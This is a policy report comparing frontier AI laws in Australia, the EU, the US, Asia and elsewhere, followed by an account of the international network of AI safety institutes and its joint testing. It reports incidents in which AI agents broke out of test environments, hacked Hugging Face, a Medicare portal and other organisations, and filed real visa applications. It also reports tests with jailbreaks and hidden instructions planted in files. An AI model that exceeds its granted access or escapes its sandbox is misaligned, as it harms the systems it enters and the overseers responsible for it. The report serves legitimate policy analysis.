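The AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for uses of AI, such as recruitment, and another for general-purpose models. Any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documents, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then:

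- test the model, including by trying to draw out dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- protect the model against theft and intrusion
- report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories write a "Safety and Security Framework", and Australia's plan would require companies to publish a document with almost the same name. Australian officials probably borrowed this from the EU. The similarity would suit the companies, which could adapt one document for both places.

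The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Australian institute could employ about that many people on its average budget, so if Australia set demanding duties, it would have a small team to check them, as the EU does.

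As Matulionyte noted in July, the EU has weakened some of the Act's requirements and postponed some deadlines after developers complained that strict rules slow them down. The delays mainly affect high-risk uses. The Commission had proposed postponing the rules for recruitment software to as late as December 2027, so job applicants in Europe are also still waiting for protections like those in Australia's abandoned guardrails. The duties for new frontier models took effect on time, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they sold before August 2025.

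The Commission's first enforcement work concerns the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.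 A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The companies could argue in their defence that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that both sets of hacks happened during tests. The Commission could respond that a developer with other models on sale in Europe failed to assess the risks of its internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act requires such an assessment. The planned Australian standards would require security controls at every stage of development, which would make the companies' defence harder to use if the final law keeps that wording.

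### US federal policy

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test, so companies choose when to disclose it. For example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

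The Trump administration has relied on agreements and pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The US government can therefore stop a release without a new law, but there are no published rules for when it will do so.

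The White House has also demanded incident reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by saying developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. A company that did not report an incident would risk the government's anger rather than a set fine.

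Fischer and Presta list another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. Such promises can take effect much sooner than a law, but companies can also drop them more quickly.

Three major proposals for frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which goes further than anything Australia has announced. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Australian parliamentary committee recommended. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the proposals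 is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above US$500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law does not require them to let the government test their models.

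Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will set a shorter ordinary limit of 72 hours. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, of at least bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

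Arnold and Llerena objected that a company or regulator often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until someone has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, but under these laws the duty to report depends on its result. The laws also require little more in a report than the date and a brief summary. An official who received such a report about the Medicare breach might not have learned how the agent got in or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

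The US state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to US$1 million for each violation, and New York up to US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU could fine a developer with yearly sales of US$20 billion up to US$600 million.

### Britain, Canada and Asia

Britain has no law for frontier developers, although it has one of the best-funded safety institutes, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models through agreements. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, sets reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, but they apply to operators of essential and digital services. The duty to report therefore falls on the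 organisation that is attacked, which would have been little use in June, when the victim did not know that anything had happened.

Canada's experience is closer to Australia's. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated high-impact systems, a category similar to Australia's high-risk AI. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Canada still relies mainly on general laws and a voluntary code for generative AI.

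South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users about high-impact and generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations also have to assess and reduce risks, and keep a system for monitoring and responding to incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Matulionyte considered the law much less strict than the EU's. Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. A similar rule could be useful to Australia because it would give the government someone to hold responsible when a developer serves the country entirely from overseas.

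Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 imposes no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the law allows the government to investigate cases of harm and offer guidance. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents that it released in January 2026, and offers companies free software for testing their systems. Neither country has an AI law that requires developers to report a breach by an agent, though their ordinary hacking and privacy laws still apply.

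China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, and providers must register their algorithms and report illegal content. The Chinese government uses these rules largely to control the information chatbots give the public. They are therefore a poor model for Australia's safety duties, but they show that compulsory checks before release are possible.

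Malaysia is also preparing an AI law. Its National AI Office consulted the public on an AI Governance Bill from 10 to 31 July 2026, starting five days before Albanese's speech on the Australian standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office opened consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026), the bill would apply to AI systems placed on the market. This suggests it would be broader than Australia's planned safety duties, which would leave out ordinary business software.

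### The rules side by side

The table covers rules made specifically for AI, as they stood in early December 2026. General laws on hacking, privacy and consumer protection also apply to AI.

| Place | Who is covered | Testing before release | Incident deadline | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Frontier AI companies operating in the country | Independent assessment, timing undecided | "Rapid", no figure yet | New AI safety regulator | Undecided | Announced; legislation planned for early 2027 |
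| EU | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Required of the developer; the Commission can also test | Without undue delay | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US federal | Leading developers, by agreement | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release | "Immediate", without a statute | None for the framework; Commerce for export controls | None under the framework | Executive order; three major proposals in Congress |
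| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above US$500 million in revenue | Developer's own assessment, with a published summary | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Attorney General | US$1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Developer's own assessment | 72 hours | Attorney General, with a new state office | US$3 million for a repeat violation | In force from January 2027 |
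| UK | No frontier AI law | Voluntary | None | None | None | Promised in 2024 |
| Canada | No frontier AI law | Voluntary | None | None | None | Earlier bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| South Korea | High-impact and generative AI, with extra duties above 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own assessment | No fixed limit | Science ministry | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; fines delayed |
| Japan | Companies that develop or use AI | Voluntary | None | None; the government gives guidance | None | In force since 2025 |
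| Singapore | Organisations that choose to take part | Voluntary | None | None | None | Voluntary frameworks |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment for some services | Prompt, for illegal content | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Set mostly by other laws | In force since August 2023 |

If Parliament passes the six duties as announced, Australia's rules will be among the stricter ones in the table. The EU's are the closest comparison, since both would combine duties on developers with official access to models and substantial fines. But the details that matter most for enforcement are still undecided. If the maximum fine is set near South Korea's, the six duties would have much less effect.

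### The same breach under four sets of rules

Suppose the events of June happened again after all these rules took effect. A large American developer's research agent, running on a model the company never intends to sell, enters an Australian government statistics portal and copies credentials and totals, but no personal records. The company documents the breach on 1 March and tells nobody until 30 March, the same 29-day delay as OpenAI's.

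**Under the Australian proposal**, the company would almost certainly have to tell the federal government, because even the narrowest version of the planned reporting duty covers security breaches like this one. ABC News described the duty as also covering "misaligned behavior", which would be a second reason to report the incident. With a 72-hour limit, the report would be due on 4 March, and the company could be fined for missing that date.

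**Under EU law**, the answer is uncertain on three points, the first of which is the exemption for research. The Act does apply to "testing in real world conditions", and giving an agent live internet access partly fits that description. But the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so a training exercise with research questions may not count.

The type of harm is also a problem. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of four results:

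- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Copying statistics and credentials does not clearly cause any of these. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Lawyers disagree even about the larger Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta thought the definition arguably did not cover it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the company had to report it, but that future incidents might not have to be reported.

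Finally, the portal is in Australia, and the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU. The AI Office would have a stronger case over a break-in at a French agency than over one in Canberra. If the duty did apply, the company would have to tell the AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act's words, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would be 6 March. A report made on 30 March would be hard to defend, and the fine could reach 3 per cent of turnover.

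**Under California's law**, the company would probably have no duty to report. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. The agent got past the portal's limits, but there is no sign that it deceived its developer. Entering a poorly protected website is also weak evidence of catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged even the Hugging Face breach to be below their threshold, though agents in that case had found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to escape from a sealed test environment.

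**New York's law** would give the same result because it has the same definition. Its shorter deadline makes no difference, since the company does not have to report the incident.

| Rules | Who the company would tell | Due date, if the duty applies | Does it apply? | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian proposal | The federal government | 4 March, if the limit is 72 hours | Almost certainly | Undecided |
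| EU AI Act | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 6 March under the code of practice | Disputed | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Probably not | US$1 million |
| New York | The new state office | 4 March | Probably not | US$1 million for a first violation |

None of these AI laws makes informing the victim the main duty. In June the victim was a federal agency, so a report to the Australian government would, in principle, have reached the right place. If the agent had entered a private hospital's system, the hospital would have depended on officials to pass on the warning. A report to the EU's AI Office about an Australian website would help Australia only if the office shared it. The EU Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement.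 Australia could seek such an agreement before its own law passes, since American developers will often have to report to the EU first.

Criminal law would not fill the gap in the United States. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law requires proof that access was intentional, a requirement that is also the likely obstacle to prosecution in Australia.

The difference in outcomes comes mainly from what triggers a report. In the American states and, to a lesser degree, the EU, the trigger depends on how much harm an incident caused, while under Australia's proposal it depends on whether a certain kind of event happened. Events are easier to recognise than harm in the first few days, and an event-based trigger also covers failures that happened to do little damage, but it produces more reports. Dempsey writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*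 that one tally of misaligned behaviour at frontier companies reached tens of thousands of incidents.

GovAI recommended that governments extend reporting to near misses and to models that companies use only for training, evaluation or other internal work. It also recommended rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Australia has announced neither of these two measures. The June breach shows the value of keeping records, because OpenAI could find it only by using old ones it had kept. Unless the law also requires companies to look for incidents, a deadline that starts when a company discovers one gives an advantage to companies that don't search carefully.

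### Whether Australia is the "first mover"

Albanese's phrase "first mover" could refer to several things. ABC News quoted him using it twice on 10 November, once as "the first mover" and once, more modestly, as "a first-mover in these areas".

If he meant the first country to legislate, the claim is wrong, because China's rules date from 2023 and the EU's from 2024. By July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and South Korea have since brought laws into force, while Australia has yet to introduce a bill. Australia could have acted earlier, since its government proposed guardrails a year before California's governor signed SB 53.

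The claim is stronger if it is about combining several subjects in one law. In July the government said Australia would be the first country to bring the economic, social, national security and environmental sides of AI into a single framework, White & Case reported. Matulionyte called this overstated and pointed to the EU AI Act, which covers some of the same subjects. Besides its safety duties, the Act requires developers to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from training and to record how much energy a model uses. According to a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. Australia would need the same approach to protect its novelists' work from being used in training overseas.

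The EU Act does not require data centres to pay for new power stations or put energy into the grid, and it leaves artists to opt out of having their work used for training. Australia plans to go further on both. The six safety duties would be in the same legislation as the rules on renewable energy and copyright, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). If that bill passes in its current outline, Australia will probably be the first country with one law that sets operating rules for data centres, gives artists control over the use of their work in training and regulates frontier safety.

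Being first in this sense may not make anyone safer. A combined bill lets the government bargain, for example by offering faster approvals to a company that accepts the safety duties. But a dispute about one subject, most likely copyright, can delay the others. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, saw the licensing rules as the main barrier to training models in Australia, according to So. Artists want those rules to be strict. Arabia also thought the regulator would be effective only if the country joined the frontier AI supply chain. Incident reporting has much broader support, including from OpenAI, so the government could put it in a separate bill if the copyright talks stall.

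Albanese may instead have meant that Australia was first to respond to a breach by an AI agent. Other authorities moved sooner on the Hugging Face breach, which became public in July:

- On 3 August, 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and on 20 August Alabama's issued a subpoena, Dempsey reported.
- In early September California's attorney general announced an investigation, followed by a subpoena on 30 September.
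- In October the EU's AI Office made its formal requests, and the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents.
- On 10 November Australia announced its regulator.

Australia could not have responded to the Medicare breach before September, because OpenAI had not told it. Albanese announced a regulator and six duties 47 days after making the breach public, which is quick for a government. Australia appears to be the first country to plan a dedicated AI regulator after an AI agent broke into its own systems. The EU and the American states used existing powers, so they could demand documents within weeks, but the Australian regulator will have no powers until Parliament creates it.

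Australia could still be the first to clearly require developers to report a breach like the one in June, in which an unreleased model got into someone else's system without causing serious harm. None of the foreign laws compared here clearly requires this, and Australia could legislate before the EU amends its definition or Congress passes one of its bills. Its lateness would then be an advantage, because its drafters can see where the earlier laws failed.

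## The international network of AI safety institutes

The International Network, a group of ten government bodies, exists mainly so that countries testing the same AI models can agree on how to test them. Australia helped to found it in 2024, about a year and a half before opening its own institute. The network has run joint tests and published guidance, but it has no power over AI companies or its own members.

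### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Australia, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. According to the UK government (2023), the declaration established a shared understanding of frontier AI's opportunities and risks, and of the need for governments to work together. It included no commitment to test AI models.

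A smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, but not China. It also lists companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same governments endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) at the second summit, on 21 May 2024. They intended to share resources and data, improve research methods and develop international standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe innovative and inclusive AI*. In the accompanying declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), they supported efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes,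 research programmes or other relevant institutions. This wording did not oblige Australia to open an institute, and the government did not announce one until 18 months later.

Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy could have joined because they had signed the Seoul statement, but in September the United States confirmed Kenya as the last initial member. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

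The network's members met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists a mission statement, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and more than US$11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Australia did not yet have an institute, although TIME counted one among the members. Australia's industry department took part in the network's work, with help from outside researchers.

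China's absence is the network's most important gap. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it notable because China had attended the Bletchley summit. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, and the UK AI Security Institute says it and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3. But members cannot use the network to ask Chinese officials what Chinese developers have found in unreleased models, or to agree with them on tests that both sides would trust. India is also outside the network, although it hosted the 2026 summit.

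### How the members work together

The network first divided its work into three tracks, according to slides from Korea's AI Safety Institute: synthetic content, testing, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Testing has produced the most visible results. Members agree on a set of questions or tasks, run them on the same models, and compare their scores and records. They also use each other's software, mainly Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

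The network has reported three joint exercises:

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results first published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, two for each strand |
| Material | Public tests of maths, reading and knowledge in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
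| Participants | The US, the UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Australia's main part | Discussion with other members | Judging answers and repeating tests in Mandarin | Checking annotations and running hacking tests |

### The pilot

The three institutes gave Meta's Llama model a standard set of school maths problems. The model first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the United States' test. When the teams shared their code and the model's answers, they found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of space to reason. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2 per cent, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

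On a reading test, the teams' scores differed because of their instructions to the model, not because of a bug. The model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage did not contain the answer. It scored 82.7 for the US team, which wrote detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The US score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to what it did with little help.

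These differences would matter in law. If a country imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 80, whether those duties applied to a model could depend on who wrote the instructions.

The US team alone ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given the model worked examples only in English, so members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

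### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether models that refuse dangerous requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgements.

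On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. One exception was privacy, where both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge's verdicts differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The judge often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

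Australia handled the Mandarin testing, with technical help from CSIRO's Data61, and repeated the tests in a slightly different computing environment. Its reviewers found safeguards weak against several kinds of jailbreak. They also noticed a failure that might not show in a simple score. When a prompt described a drug dealer seeking revenge on customers who had not paid, both models' responses included objections to the revenge but not to the drug dealing.

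Translation also caused problems. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violations asked for a T. S. Eliot poem that was out of copyright in Canada. The results come from a single run, with few reviewers for most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

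The exercise has had some use outside government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites it as an example of emerging evidence that safety training can weaken in other languages. The forum represents leading AI developers, who could fix the problem.

### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest exercise members had run.

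Some of the fraud and leak tasks asked an agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third kind was risky because the request was unclear, such as a request to send information to a person who had the same name as someone else. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

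The better agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 per cent. An agent failed a task if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused an innocent task or could not work the tools. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. France's institute warned that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

Hidden instructions fooled the agents less often in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers thought this was because the agents were less able to follow the malicious instructions in Farsi, not because they were more cautious. The reviewers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

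AI judges were less reliable here than in the language exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. A regulator could therefore use an AI judge to sort through thousands of records, but should not impose a fine based on its verdict alone.

For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia each changed different settings to see how much each setting affected the scores. They used 40 professional-level puzzles and an easier set of 79. The choice of puzzles affected the scores most. Removing a single tool or changing the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the limit on how much text the model could process added almost no successes.

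That last result may already be out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview kept improving as British testers gave it more computing power. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently.

Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the models could do. The report is also inconsistent about which model did worse when its answers were more random. It is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the list of key findings.

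Besides running hacking tests, Australia checked Singapore's judgements of the English answers and suggested extra measures. For expertise, it had to rely on researchers from Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales' AI Institute. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits all five organisations in both *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia could therefore contribute to joint tests without an AI safety institute, but it had no permanent public team to build on what these researchers learned.

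### From safety to measurement

The two countries with the most experienced institutes changed their focus in the first half of 2025. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated it on serious risks such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime. In June the United States turned its institute into a centre for standards and innovation. According to the Korean slides, the network had not settled who would chair it between the Paris summit in February and July.

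In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a wider trend.

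In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that US participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims make Chinese membership even less likely and could cause friction with Australia and the EU, which want to use evaluations to regulate American companies.

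The network's testing work changed less than its new name might suggest. The 2024 pilot was already about methods, and its organisers said they were not trying to produce new safety results. The United States did not withdraw. It was absent from both 2025 exercises, but its centre had adapted software used in the hacking tests, and it hosted the San Diego meeting. Work outside testing, such as work on deepfakes, has become much less prominent, and the network's main 2026 publications are about evaluation.

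In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate AI. For example, evaluators should state what a test is for, give enough detail for others to repeat it, report how uncertain the result is and consider different languages. Members had not agreed on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, or how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

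The network's members then divided some of the open questions among themselves. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about what to do first when money is short, and Canada about what to publish. The Canadian post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from the industry department ISED, also lists a post by the EU's AI Office but none by Australia. France's advice, which may suit Australia best, is to start with cheap tests and go deeper only where they show signs of a problem that would affect a decision.

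### The guidance of July 2026

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and let software mark the answers. It builds on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States has strongly influenced the network's methods despite missing two joint exercises.

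Evaluators should avoid tests so easy that all good models score nearly full marks, and tests whose answers the model may have seen in training. They should also record every change they make to the instructions and check a sample of the software's marks against human judgement.

The guidance settles part of the disagreement over the pilot's reading test. Evaluators comparing models should always mark answers the same way, but they may give each model different instructions to find the best it can do. If the three institutes had followed this advice, they would have decided beforehand whether they wanted the model's best score or its typical one.

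However, the guidance leaves out much of what Australia most needs. It does not cover tests of agents, of safeguards or of how likely a model is to misbehave. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the guidance also does not explain how to interpret results. The Australian institute contributed to the guidance, but a model could do well on every kind of test it covers and still behave as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare breach.

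Even experienced testers have trouble with agents. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Advice on keeping agents inside the test environment would be especially useful to Australia, which is building its own testing team.

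### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits bring together more countries than the network does, and at a higher political level. Their names have changed, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Australia signed the main statements at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. China also signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

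Summits can get promises from companies as well as governments. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Australia's planned standards would make a similar promise a legal duty. The summits also give the network deadlines and an audience. The network presented the language exercise at the time of the Paris summit and planned to meet again in India.

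The International AI Safety Report, which also began at Bletchley, reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work. It does not test models or recommend particular laws. More than 100 independent experts contributed, and more than 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute. Liming Zhu of Data61 represented Australia.

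The report is probably more useful to Australian ministers than the network's technical guidance, because it gives them a scientific summary that no single company or government controls. China, which the network leaves out, has also had an expert on the report's panel. But the report is limited to evidence that researchers and companies are willing to share.

### Whether small institutes gain by dividing the work

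The network lets institutes divide the work, since no small institute can do everything. Canada had reviewers who could judge answers in Farsi and Telugu, Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and Australia tested Mandarin. Singapore ran most of the language and fraud tests, so the others did not have to. The pilot also showed that a second team is useful, because Singapore's low maths score might have gone unnoticed without the others for comparison.

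Sceptics can argue that the network mostly exchanges information about methods. It took 20 months to produce its first guidance, which covers only one type of test. The joint exercises used public tests and mostly downloadable models, so they required little cooperation from developers. The reports do not disclose which model got which score, so customers cannot use them to choose the safer one. Britain and the United States also assessed Kimi K3 as a pair rather than through the network.

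Australia could also have had much of this without joining the network, because the guidance, reports and testing software are free to everyone. Its agreement with Britain gives it more direct access to British expertise, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes that agreement separately from the network. Membership mainly adds practice in running tests, personal contacts and a say in the guidance.

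The network cannot make a company hand over a model, and its members do not have to follow its guidance or act on a bad result. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but only to enforce EU law. An institute that gets confidential access through an agreement with a developer may be unable to share its findings with the other members.

Members of the network have shared the work of improving tests, but there is no public evidence that they divide the testing of new frontier models among themselves and rely on each other's results. If they did, Australia's small institute could specialise, for example in risks to agriculture, while Britain tested a model's hacking skills.

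Countries need common testing methods before they can accept each other's results, and national law could then give those methods legal force. The EU's code of practice already calls for evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Australia could write similar requirements into its standards so that its regulator could accept a British test without repeating it. Parliament would need to allow this, and companies would have to let the institutes share the results.

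## Access to frontier models through companies and allies

Outside the International Network, Australia relies on companies and allied governments for early information about frontier AI and for access to finished models. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of the best models overnight.

### Agreements with companies

Industry minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2026, the first agreement with a leading AI company under the National AI Plan. Under the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the company will hold "technical exchanges" with the Australian institute about new capabilities and risks, help the government study AI's economic effects, and follow the official expectations for data centres.

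The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements. It does not mention unreleased models, joint tests or incident reports. Anthropic (2026) went further in its announcement, saying it would share its findings on risks and take part in joint evaluations. It compared the arrangement with those it has in the United States, Britain and Japan, which include early access. Australia may therefore get similar access, but only for as long as Anthropic chooses to give it.

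Officials expected to settle the details of the memorandum later. A ministerial briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), compared it to a "head agreement" under which departments could negotiate further deals, including on safety. The agenda for a technical meeting with Anthropic covered how to report a crisis that might affect public safety. This was months before officials learned that another developer's agent had entered the Medicare portal.

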